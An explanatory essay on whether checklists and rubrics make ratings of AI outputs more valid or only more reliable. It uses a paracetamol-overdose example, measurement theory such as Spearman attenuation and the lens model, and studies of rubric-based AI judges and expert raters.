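# Do checklists make human feedback on AI more valid, or only more consistent?

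## How people rate AI outputs, and what makes a rating reliable or valid

Human feedback on AI consists of people's judgments of an AI system's outputs. A rater reads an output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and records how good or how safe it is. Companies and researchers use these records to train and compare models and to look for dangerous behaviour. A rater can give one overall verdict, called a holistic judgment, or contribute to a decomposed rating by scoring separate aspects of the output, which a formula or a person then combines. The written set of aspects is a rubric, and a rubric whose items mostly take a yes or a no is a checklist. Checklists often make raters agree more, but they may not make the ratings more accurate. Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from older fields such as job interviewing, clinical examining and essay marking.

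Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take for a headache. The reply is clear and friendly. It warns him about alcohol, tells him to check whether his cold remedy contains paracetamol, lists symptoms that need a doctor, and suggests rest and water, but it gives a dose a hundred times too high. Two people rate the reply from 1 to 7. A nurse notices the dose and gives it a 1, while a rater with no medical training likes how thorough it is and gives it a 6. They then rate it again using a four-item checklist covering alcohol, other medicines, warning symptoms and self-care. Both tick all four items, so they now agree perfectly, but the nurse's objection is no longer recorded because no item covers the dose.

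If the checklist gains a fifth item, that the dose is within the recommended range, with the range printed beside it, the untrained rater also catches the error, and accuracy rises along with agreement. Someone who looked only at how well the two raters agreed could not tell the good checklist from the bad one. An overseer needs oversight validity, meaning that the ratings track the quality or safety the overseer cares about.

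The case is invented, but *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar one. An AI grader using the same rubric gave indistinguishable scores to a safe medical answer and a version with a hundredfold overdose. To see how common this was, the researchers took AI answers to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a physician-written rubric for every conversation, and had a second model plant one clinical error in each. Across 1,921 pairs, the original and the flawed version tied 57.7% of the time, and the flawed version scored higher in another 11.2%. For dosage errors, 68.5% of pairs tied. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of the planted errors and judged, in about 80% of their reviews, that the error would change diagnosis or management. The graders were models, and the errors were artificial. The figures show how often grading with these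 rubrics missed the planted errors, but they don't show that an overall verdict would have caught more.

### What the ratings are for

The best-known use of human ratings is to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a model trained to do what users ask. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned to score each output so that the difference between two scores matched the log odds of a labeller preferring one output to the other. These scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards producing outputs that score well. The reward model scores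 far more outputs than any person reads. If labellers consistently overlook some kind of error, nothing in this training process discourages it.

People also write rubrics and check how well models apply them. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct rubric items written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and a model grades answers against them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether answers met each item of a rubric, then checked 600 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, weighted by the importance of the items, and the disagreements clustered in softer items such as completeness and clarity. This kind of audit tests whether the model applied the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric 
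contains the right items.

A third use is evaluation. Besides choosing between the outputs of rival models, InstructGPT's labellers gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The team had at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would eventually use the text, and relied on narrower items instead. This is an argument for splitting broad questions into narrower ones, because raters can't know enough to answer some broad questions.

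Finally, people search for unsafe behaviour through adversarial probing, in which a rater talks to a model, tries to make it misbehave, and records whether it did. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used this method on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and found that raters trying to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

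The people who rate AI outputs are increasingly specialists. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report on firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and holders of PhDs to grade AI answers. Some human ratings are partly AI-generated, though. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a finding by 404 Media that some of the thousands of contractors improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Two raters who paste the same task into the same chatbot will probably agree, whatever the quality of its answer.

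### Design choices that often come bundled

Anyone who collects ratings has to decide whether raters judge the output as a whole or in parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the second approach into analytic rubrics, which score a few dimensions on graded scales, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every item to a yes-or-no proposition. Most of what people call checklists are atomic rubrics.

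A rater can give one output an absolute score or choose the better of two, which is called comparative judgment. Comparison spares raters from having to agree on what a 5 out of 7 means. But it shows only which output is better, not whether either is acceptable, so a rater could choose between two answers that both recommend an overdose. Raters can use either format to judge outputs overall or one criterion at a time. When comparing, for example, they can pick the better answer overall, or pick the more accurate one, then the clearer one, and so on down a list.

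Decomposed ratings also need an aggregation rule, which turns the item scores into one score. In HealthBench, physicians assigned each item between −10 and 10 points, and a formula divides the points an answer earns by the total positive points available. A person can instead review the item scores and decide on the overall score. Formulas differ greatly in how they treat a single serious failure. An answer that fails only the dose item out of five scores 80% if the formula adds up equally weighted items, but zero if the formula rejects any answer that fails a safety item. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) keeps a flag for safety-critical errors separate from the numerical score, so that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel it.

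Even experts can weight rubric items poorly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the items that a panel of expert personas, played by a language model, considered less essential. The result may therefore partly reflect disagreement between real experts and simulated ones.

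These decisions are independent in principle, but in practice they tend to change together.

| Ratings | What the rater judges | Format | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rankings, Ouyang and colleagues | The whole output | Comparison | In the rater's head |
| Quality scores, Ouyang and colleagues | The whole output | Absolute, 1 to 7 | In the rater's head |
| Rule ratings, Glaese and colleagues | One rule at a time | Absolute | In the agreement analysis, any broken rule counts as a violation |
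| HealthBench | One item at a time | Absolute | Weighted points |

A developer who moves from the first row to the last stops comparing whole outputs and starts scoring parts of each output on an absolute scale, then combines those scores with a formula instead of relying on overall judgment. The developer has probably also replaced human raters with a model. If the ratings improve, nobody can tell whether splitting the judgment into parts was the cause.

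### Reliability, validity and the standard they depend on

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues considered that quite high for such a complex task, though random choices between two options would agree half the time. A second group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test that the first group passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher rate doesn't show that the unscreened group judged better, but a manager comparing the groups on agreement alone would have had to prefer it.

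Validity is how closely ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. If the nurse's low score reflects the danger of the dose, it is valid even though her colleague disagrees. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns the distinction between reliability and validity into two tests. A verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it should change when a small edit alters that quality. A judge that gave every answer the same mark would get a perfect score on the first test. Seven AI judges scored 0.945 on the first test but only 0.319 on the second.

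To measure validity, a researcher needs something to check the ratings against, which validation research calls the criterion. AI researchers often use "criterion" to mean an entry on a rubric, so "item" is a safer name for the entry. For the paracetamol reply, a suitable criterion would be a pharmacist's judgment of whether the advice was safe. If the pharmacist hasn't seen the checklist, that judgment is also an independent standard.

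Standards can also be flawed. Criterion contamination means that the standard reflects something it should not, as when the pharmacist reads the four-item checklist first and then passes the reply because it satisfies every item. Criterion deficiency means that the standard leaves out part of what matters. In the clinical review by Farrow and colleagues, for example, reviewers had to say whether each planted error would change diagnosis or management, and they often disagreed about invented evidence and overconfident statements. Such errors can mislead a reader about how far to trust the advice without changing the treatment, so the question did not capture their harm well. Checklists can have the same two faults, by including irrelevant items or leaving out relevant ones, as with the missing dose.

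Raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes, which raises reliability without improving validity. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports something similar in a small study of legal reasoning. Three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but their ratings followed a different pattern from the human consensus. Calling that pattern an error assumes that the human consensus was right, which is debatable in legal reasoning.

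Random rating error, such as a tired rater's slip, weakens the correlation between ratings and any standard. The true-score correlation is the correlation two measures would have without that error. We can use it to ask whether a checklist measures the right thing more closely than an overall verdict does, or only measures the same thing with less noise. Lost holistic signal is valid information in an overall judgment that the checklist score does not contain, such as the information in the nurse's 1 out of 7 that her four ticks left out.

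### From single preferences to prompt-specific rubrics

InstructGPT's reward model learned from overall rankings alone. Later in 2022, Sparrow's developers wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements and another on financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time. Raters still made overall judgments in a separate task, where they picked the best of several replies, and the developers used both kinds of data in training.

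Glaese and colleagues then tested whether specific rules worked better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break either one specific rule or a single general rule against harmful statements. New raters judged the conversations against every rule, with two raters per conversation. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha is a stricter measure than the percentages reported for InstructGPT, and the two are not directly comparable. When the team merged the specific answers into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule, alpha was 0.53 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59). For the general rule it was 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46), and the intervals do not overlap. This is a solid gain in reliability, but the merged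 verdict also drew on more judgments than the general one, which can by itself make a score more stable.

The same experiment gives mixed evidence on validity. Participants working from only the general rule seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example of harm, so the specific rules drew participants' attention to harms they would otherwise have missed. But the list of specific rules was incomplete. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the open-ended general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered, all of them involving misinformation or hazardous information.

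The team also trained two automatic classifiers. One that worked rule by rule detected violations better than one that made a single safety judgment, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well each classifier predicted whether raters had found any rule broken. They do not measure whether the rules captured harm.

Over the following years, explicit criteria spread through AI evaluation. Chen and colleagues trace rubrics to educational measurement and describe a shift, up to 2023, from single verdicts towards named dimensions of quality, which developers then began to use to guide training as well as grade the results. By 2025 and 2026, many rubrics applied to only one prompt. HealthBench, from 2025, and RaR-Science, a set of science questions, both use rubrics of this type. In the sample that Xie and colleagues used, the RaR-Science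 rubrics have 6 to 11 items each. Models now write many such rubrics, and developers use the resulting scores directly as training rewards.

Unlike a general list, a rubric written for one prompt can name the exact facts that a good answer must get right. In tests by Farrow and colleagues, question-specific items separated sound answers from flawed ones better than generic items did, but only when they mentioned the fact altered by the error. Rubric length also matters. HealthBench rubrics averaged about 11 items per question, while those of HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built around clinicians' own tasks, averaged about two. On HealthBench Professional, the sound and flawed answers tied 89% of the time.

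## How a checklist can change validity: the arithmetic

The four-item and five-item paracetamol checklists both brought the two raters into agreement, but only the five-item one made their ratings correct. Charles Spearman's 1904 formula for how random error weakens a correlation can be used to separate these effects. It predicts how much validity a checklist should add if it only makes ratings more consistent. If the actual gain is larger, the ratings have also come closer to measuring the right thing, and if it is smaller, they have moved away from it.

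### How random error hides a relationship

Classical test theory, which grew out of Spearman's work, treats every score as a true score plus a random error. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with students who flip a coin before giving their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from one student comes close to that student's age. The true score is the average over endless repetitions, which can differ from the actual value. If every student also subtracted two years, their true scores would be two years below their actual ages.

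In this framework, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. Variance measures how widely scores spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Validity is the correlation between the ratings and a standard. To calculate it, divide their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, by the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose the ratings and the standard both contain random error, and these errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, which is the same as it would be between the two sets of true scores. But they do widen the spread of both measures. The standard deviation of the true scores equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times the square root of their reliability. The observed correlation therefore has the same numerator as the true-score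 correlation and a larger denominator, which gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

observed validity = true-score correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of standard)

If overall verdicts have a reliability of 0.375 and a true-score correlation of 0.82 with quality, their validity against a perfect standard is 0.82 × √0.375, or 0.50. Against a pharmacist whose judgments have a reliability of 0.64, the same verdicts have a validity of 0.50 × √0.64, or 0.40.

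Validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, because a true-score correlation cannot exceed 1. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges that rate AI work in different occupations, split the human raters in each occupation into random halves 200 times and correlated the halves' average scores. The median correlation was 0.049, which implies a reliability of about 0.093 for the full set of raters. Even a perfect measure of occupation-level quality would then correlate only about 0.30 with the human averages. For broader families of occupations, the reliability was 0.731, so the limit is about 0.85. The low occupation-level reliability also reflects differences between the tasks that the two halves rated, so it overstates how much people disagree about the same piece of work.

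The formula also gives a benchmark for checklists. A checklist that raises reliability without changing the true-score correlation should multiply validity by the square root of the ratio of the new reliability to the old. Doubling reliability, for example, should multiply validity by about 1.41. If ratings made with and without the checklist are compared against the same standard, the standard's reliability cancels out, so a researcher can use the benchmark without knowing how reliable the pharmacist is.

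This arithmetic holds only if errors in the ratings are unrelated to errors in the standard. Criterion contamination breaks that condition because the two measures then share errors, which raise their covariance and make the observed validity too high.

### Why agreement counts shared error as signal

Researchers usually estimate the reliability of ratings by correlating two raters' scores, but they have to assume a lot to interpret that correlation. According to the Personality Project chapter, two tests yield only three known quantities (two variances and a covariance), while the underlying model has ten unknowns. To solve the model, researchers usually assume that both tests are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. Raters who overlook the same things violate the second assumption.

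In a simple model, each rating is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the quality of the output, an error that all raters share, and an error specific to the individual rater. Suppose that for one overall verdict these parts have variances of 1, 0.5 and 2.5, for a total of 4. Any two raters have the first two parts in common, so the correlation between their ratings, which measures agreement, is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. Validity is the correlation between a rating and quality, which is 1 ÷ √4, or 0.50. Removing the individual error leaves a true score with a variance of 1.5, and its correlation with quality is 1 ÷ √1.5, or 0.82.

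Now take three invented checklists that all raise agreement to 0.75.

| Ratings (one rater) | Variance from quality | Shared error | Individual error | Agreement | True-score correlation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Checklist A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Checklist B | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Checklist C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

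Checklist A cuts individual error and changes nothing else. It might define a 5 out of 7, so that strict and lenient raters use the scale the same way. Agreement doubles, and validity rises by a factor of 1.41, exactly as the attenuation formula predicts.

Checklist B resembles the four paracetamol items. It halves the weight of quality in the ratings, which cuts the variance due to quality to a quarter of its previous value. It also more than doubles the shared error, because all raters now attend to the same incomplete list. The covariance with quality falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation is √2, so validity drops to 0.35. Raters agree twice as well as they did without a checklist, but their ratings track quality less closely.

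Checklist C resembles the five-item version. It removes most of the error that raters shared, so validity rises to 0.83, above the benchmark of 0.71. Agreement is 0.75 in all three cases, and recruiting more raters would not help distinguish the checklists. Extra raters could show whether some are noisier than others, but an error that everyone makes would still look like quality, and only a standard from outside the group can separate the two.

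Psychologists have disagreed about whether agreement between raters counts as reliability. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, point out that supervisors differ systematically in how they rate employees, and that these differences are not random measurement error. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings can therefore be higher or lower than the true reliability. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, reply that these correlations do estimate reliability, and that Murphy and DeShon's reasoning would rule out applying the traditional measurement models to job ratings or to other measures in the field.

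How a checklist affects validity depends largely on what the disagreement between raters consists of. If we correlated the two paracetamol raters' scores, the nurse's knowledge of the dose would count as individual error. Schmidt and colleagues' position allows for this, since they hold that reliability and validity are separate questions.

Consistent bias can also do practical harm when agreement looks excellent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines how often statistical tests run on an AI judge's scores find a difference where none exists. On rating-scale data, the risk of these false alarms was highest, for most measures of agreement, when agreement was in the range researchers label "almost perfect". The risk was still high at 0.90 agreement and returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

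### What more raters can and cannot fix

Adding raters is the obvious alternative to a checklist. When several people rate the same output and someone averages their scores, quality and shared error stay as they were, while individual error shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result. If two raters correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

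k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For five overall verdicts with an r of 0.375, this comes to 1.875 ÷ 2.5, or 0.75. Averaging reduces the individual error variance from 2.5 to 0.5 and leaves the other two variances at 1 and 0.5, so validity is 0.71. These results are identical to Checklist A's. If a checklist does no better than A, its advantage over averaging is only in cost, and a developer should compare the cost of writing and applying it with that of four more raters.

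Something like this equivalence may hold in hiring. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) cites an estimate that the average of three or four unstructured interviews is about as valid as one structured interview. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger, 1990) found that a simple equation predicted the validity of averaged judgments very accurately, and that the gains could be very large when the judges overlapped little.

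Adding raters helps less when their errors are correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for this: a panel of J judges is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the worked example, two people giving overall verdicts each have an error variance of 3, of which 0.5 is shared, so ρ is about 0.17. Five such raters are equivalent to three independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than six.

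Shared error therefore limits what averaging can achieve. As more overall verdicts are averaged, the validity of the average approaches the true-score correlation of 0.82. One person using Checklist C does slightly better, at 0.83. An unlimited panel using Checklist B would reach only 0.41, below the 0.50 of one person with no checklist.

The same limit applies to panels of AI judges. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, uses Spearman–Brown to describe how reliability grows as developers add judges to a panel. The formula uses the average correlation between judges, so a panel of models that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, will appear highly reliable. *CoEval* tests for that kind of bias separately by correlating scores with features such as response length, but this check can catch only shared errors that somebody has thought of in advance.

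Agreement among experts also doesn't reliably show which panels to trust. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert forecasts with actual outcomes and concluded that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed.

### When more reliable items measure worse

A checklist's reliability also depends on how closely its items agree. Several items that all track quality give a steadier total than one, for the same reason that several raters do, and test developers have long favoured items that correlate highly. Past a certain point, though, making items more alike lowers validity. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954 and called reliability a "paradoxical" property of a test because validity does not always rise with it.

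Others had noticed the problem before her. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to Harold Gulliksen, who observed in 1945 that the variance of test scores is greatest when half the people score zero and the other half score full marks, which nobody would want. Gulliksen nonetheless advised test developers who wanted high reliability to choose highly correlated items of equal difficulty. A year later, Ledyard Tucker explained that if items of equal difficulty were perfectly reliable, each person would pass either all of them or none, so the test could only sort people into two groups.

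A calculation like Tucker's shows how validity can rise and then fall as checklist items become more alike. The checklist has ten yes-or-no items. The quality of the outputs follows a bell curve, and an output passes an item when its quality plus some random noise is above average. The rows below differ only in the amount of noise, and less noise makes the items more alike.

| Correlation between items | Reliability of the total | Validity of the total |
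|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

As noise decreases, reliability and validity at first rise together. Then reliability keeps rising to 1 while validity falls below its starting value. With some noise, an output slightly above average passes about six of the ten items and an excellent one passes nine or ten, so the total still reflects degrees of quality. Without noise, both pass all ten, and the total no longer separates them. Items of varying difficulty would avoid this, because an excellent output could then pass hard items that a decent one fails.

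Items can also overlap too much in what they cover. Suppose quality is the sum of accuracy and clarity, which are unrelated and equally weighted, and every item carries as much noise as signal. If a two-item checklist has one item for each, the items do not correlate, and the checklist's validity is 0.71. If a second accuracy item replaces the clarity item, the two items correlate at 0.50, but validity drops to 0.58. A developer who prunes a checklist by dropping the items that fit poorly with the rest would make this mistake.

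Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, objected that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable for studying the paradox, because the relation between test scores and ability is curved. With a more suitable coefficient, the paradox remained but over a smaller range, and Lord thought that people had greatly exaggerated its extent in real achievement and aptitude tests. In the table, too, validity starts to fall only once items correlate at about 0.5. Content can narrow under less extreme conditions, so narrowing is probably the greater danger for checklists.

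### What the listed items leave out

The calculations so far treat an overall verdict as a single number. The lens model, which psychologists developed to study judgment, relates that number to the pieces of information, or cues, that a judge could have used. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe an early application by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to an inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

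Hursch, Hammond and Hursch turned the model into an equation in 1964. Tucker, who had earlier explained the attenuation paradox, published another version the same year, and a recollection published by the Brunswik Society (2022) describes Tucker's as the one in use today. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, set out how it works. A researcher takes the same list of cues and fits two weighted sums to it, one that best predicts the outcome and one that best predicts the judge's verdicts. For AI ratings, the cues can be the items of a checklist and the outcome an independent standard. The equation is

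validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²) × (1 − Rₛ²))

- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome: how closely the best weighted sum of the items correlates with the standard.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency: how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- G is the judge's knowledge of how the items matter: the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something valid that the weighted items miss.

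The equation follows from splitting both the outcome and the verdict into a part that the items predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the items, and therefore with the predicted parts. The covariance between the two predicted parts gives the first term, and the covariance between the two remainders gives the second.

When a formula scores the checklist, it always weights the items in the same way, so consistency becomes 1. This leaves no remainder, so the second term of the sum vanishes and validity equals G × Rₑ. The scores become more consistent but lose the holistic signal, which is whatever the judge knew beyond the items.

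The trade can raise or lower validity, depending on the values of these terms. Suppose G is 0.9, and Rₑ and Rₛ are both 0.7. If C is 0.3, the judge's overall verdicts have a validity of 0.44 + 0.15, or 0.59. A formula that applied the judge's own weights without lapses would reach 0.63, a small improvement. If C is 0.5, the overall verdicts reach 0.70 while the formula stays at 0.63, so the checklist lowers validity. The two are equally valid when C is about 0.37.

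C has averaged only about 0.08 in past studies, and Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) cite that figure in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* as grounds for leaving C out of their analysis. An average that low favours formulas. But in many lens model studies, the judges worked from short written profiles and had little information beyond the listed cues. Someone who reads a chatbot's whole answer sees far more than a checklist records, so C could be larger in that case.

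The name "consistency" can also mislead. A low Rₛ may mean that a judge is erratic, giving different verdicts on the same information. It may equally mean that the judge steadily uses something that isn't on the list, or combines the items in a way that a weighted sum cannot express, as when two omissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. The nurse looks inconsistent when judged against the four paracetamol items because she gives low marks to some answers that meet all four and high marks to others, depending on the dose. Having her rate the same answers again without seeing her earlier scores would help to distinguish her from an erratic judge, who would change her verdicts, while the nurse would mostly repeat hers.

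The lens model takes cues as given, like a temperature reading, but the items on a checklist are themselves judgments. Adding "dose within the recommended range" as a fifth item raises Rₑ if raters check the dose. If they tick the item without checking, it predicts little and Rₑ falls, however well chosen the items are.

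## Agreement studies, and standards built from the checklist itself

Researchers who want to show that a checklist works often report that raters who use it agree with one another, or that its scores match labels people produced using the same checklist. Either result can be mistaken for evidence of validity. Because the raters share their criteria with each other and with the people who produced the labels, both results could come out well even if the checklist leaves out something important, such as the dose.

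### How much agreement comes from sharing criteria

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, compared how well three judges agree when they share criteria and when each writes its own. The judges were AI models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), not people. They scored answers from 32 language models to 100 tasks, from fiction to financial reports. In the baseline condition, all three judges used the same criteria for a task, taken from a benchmark called WritingBench. In the other condition, each judge first described what it knew about that kind of writing and which biases might affect its scores, then wrote a five-part rubric and scored the answer with it. For a Gothic horror story, the WritingBench criteria included suspense and grammar, while a judge-written rubric included "Psychological Ambiguity" and "Restraint in Revelation".

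The researchers used answers from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and varied what the judges shared to find out which kind of sharing mattered. The figures below are correlations between pairs of judges.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1, all pairs | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini and GPT only | Qwen3-235B, all pairs | Qwen3-235B, Gemini and GPT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
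| Five headings | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | No figure | 0.61 | No figure | 0.65 |

The five headings were content, style, structure, language and creativity, and each judge still used its own criteria for what counted as good under each one. Giving the judges these headings raised their average agreement from 0.24 to 0.62. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of total agreement to rubric structure, because the rise makes up about 62% of the final figure. Sharing the whole rubric added almost nothing for the one pair of judges with results in both conditions, whose agreement rose by 0.02 on one model's answers and fell by 0.03 on the other's. When the researchers instead fixed a rubric in advance and reused it for every judge and every run, that pair's agreement dropped to 0.42 and 0.31.

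The 0.24 is lower than the correlations in the paper's main comparison, which were 0.52 to 0.72 for baseline judges, who shared the WritingBench criteria, and 0.38 to 0.59 for judges who wrote their own rubrics. The lack of shared criteria helps explain why 0.24 is below the baseline range. But the second range seems to come from the same condition as the 0.24, and Song and colleagues don't explain why those figures differ. They calculate agreement in two ways, sometimes from each answer's average score and sometimes from the scores on separate criteria. If the 0.24 came from separate criteria, it would partly reflect a mismatch, since the first criterion in Claude's rubric may have nothing to do with the first in Gemini's. In the main comparison, agreement falls by about a quarter to a third when judges stop sharing criteria. Both sets of figures show a drop, but its size is uncertain.

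Song and colleagues think much of the baseline agreement is an illusion, because the judges all reward fluent, well-formatted writing and miss deeper faults. In their best example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering private tutoring to schoolchildren in China. With the shared criteria, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. After the judges had written out background on the subject, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave the pitch 3.7. Both pointed out the ban and contradictions in the financial projections. Gemini stayed at 9.9, so agreement collapsed because two of the three judges had identified a serious fault, comparable to the overdose.

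However, the researchers picked that example from the cases with the widest disagreement, and they had no human ratings to check the scores against. They acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate. Lower agreement could mean that writing a rubric from scratch adds noise. They argue that noise would lower agreement everywhere, whereas agreement rose in education (by 0.22) and academic writing (by 0.27), where professionals have settled standards, and fell slightly in literature (by 0.06). But two large rises and one small fall are hard to reconcile with the overall drop they report, which weakens the argument. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, training on the baseline preferences improved quality only until step 400, while training on preferences from the knowledge-based rubrics improved it until step 1,200. This is closer to evidence of validity, but they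 report only one run of each kind.

The agreement in another of their cases is more convincing. Three judges using different rubrics scored a financial report 4.53, 4.60 and 4.68, and all three marked it down for inventing overseas sales figures. Because the judges shared no criteria, a common rubric can't explain their agreement, although common training data still could.

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. The three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but on individual answers the correlation was 0.72. The rankings agreed more closely because averaging over 100 tasks removes a lot of error, and because the models ranged from barely coherent to very good. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who checks a judge by ranking models and then uses it to score single answers. The judges also agreed less about the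 answers of better models. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that surface features are no longer enough to judge the answers. Another possible explanation is that a good model's answers are all of similar quality. Random error would then make up more of the variation in their scores, so correlations would fall even if the judges made no more mistakes.

### Experts who share a rubric and still disagree

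Psychiatrists have argued about explicit diagnostic criteria for decades. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of conditions. Clinicians who saw the same patient often reached different diagnoses, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) names this poor agreement as part of the motivation for the manual. In 1980, the third edition, DSM-III, replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria. For many conditions, these were a list of symptoms and a minimum number that the patient must have, which makes them a checklist with an aggregation rule.

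In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued that the manual's strength was reliability and its weakness was validity. Its criteria helped clinicians use the same terms in the same way, but its categories were based on consensus about which symptoms go together, not on any laboratory measure. David Kupfer, who led the work on the fifth edition, replied that psychiatrists had been promising biological markers for decades and were still waiting, while patients needed diagnoses now. The two positions are compatible, since criteria can be the best available even if no one has shown that they identify real diseases. Explicit criteria did not guarantee agreement either. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the fifth edition in which kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 for some diagnoses to 0.78 for others.

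Their own study, from January 2026, found even less agreement among experts rating AI. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm, using scales with written descriptions for the points. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and comparing practice ratings. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which here is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects differences between the replies. The ICC was below 0.40, the conventional cut-off for poor agreement, on all eight factors. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clear a reply is about the limits of an AI, to 0.30 for active listening.

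The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap is modest, but its 95% interval (0.02 to 0.26) excludes zero. They disagreed as much about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations as about those on suicide.

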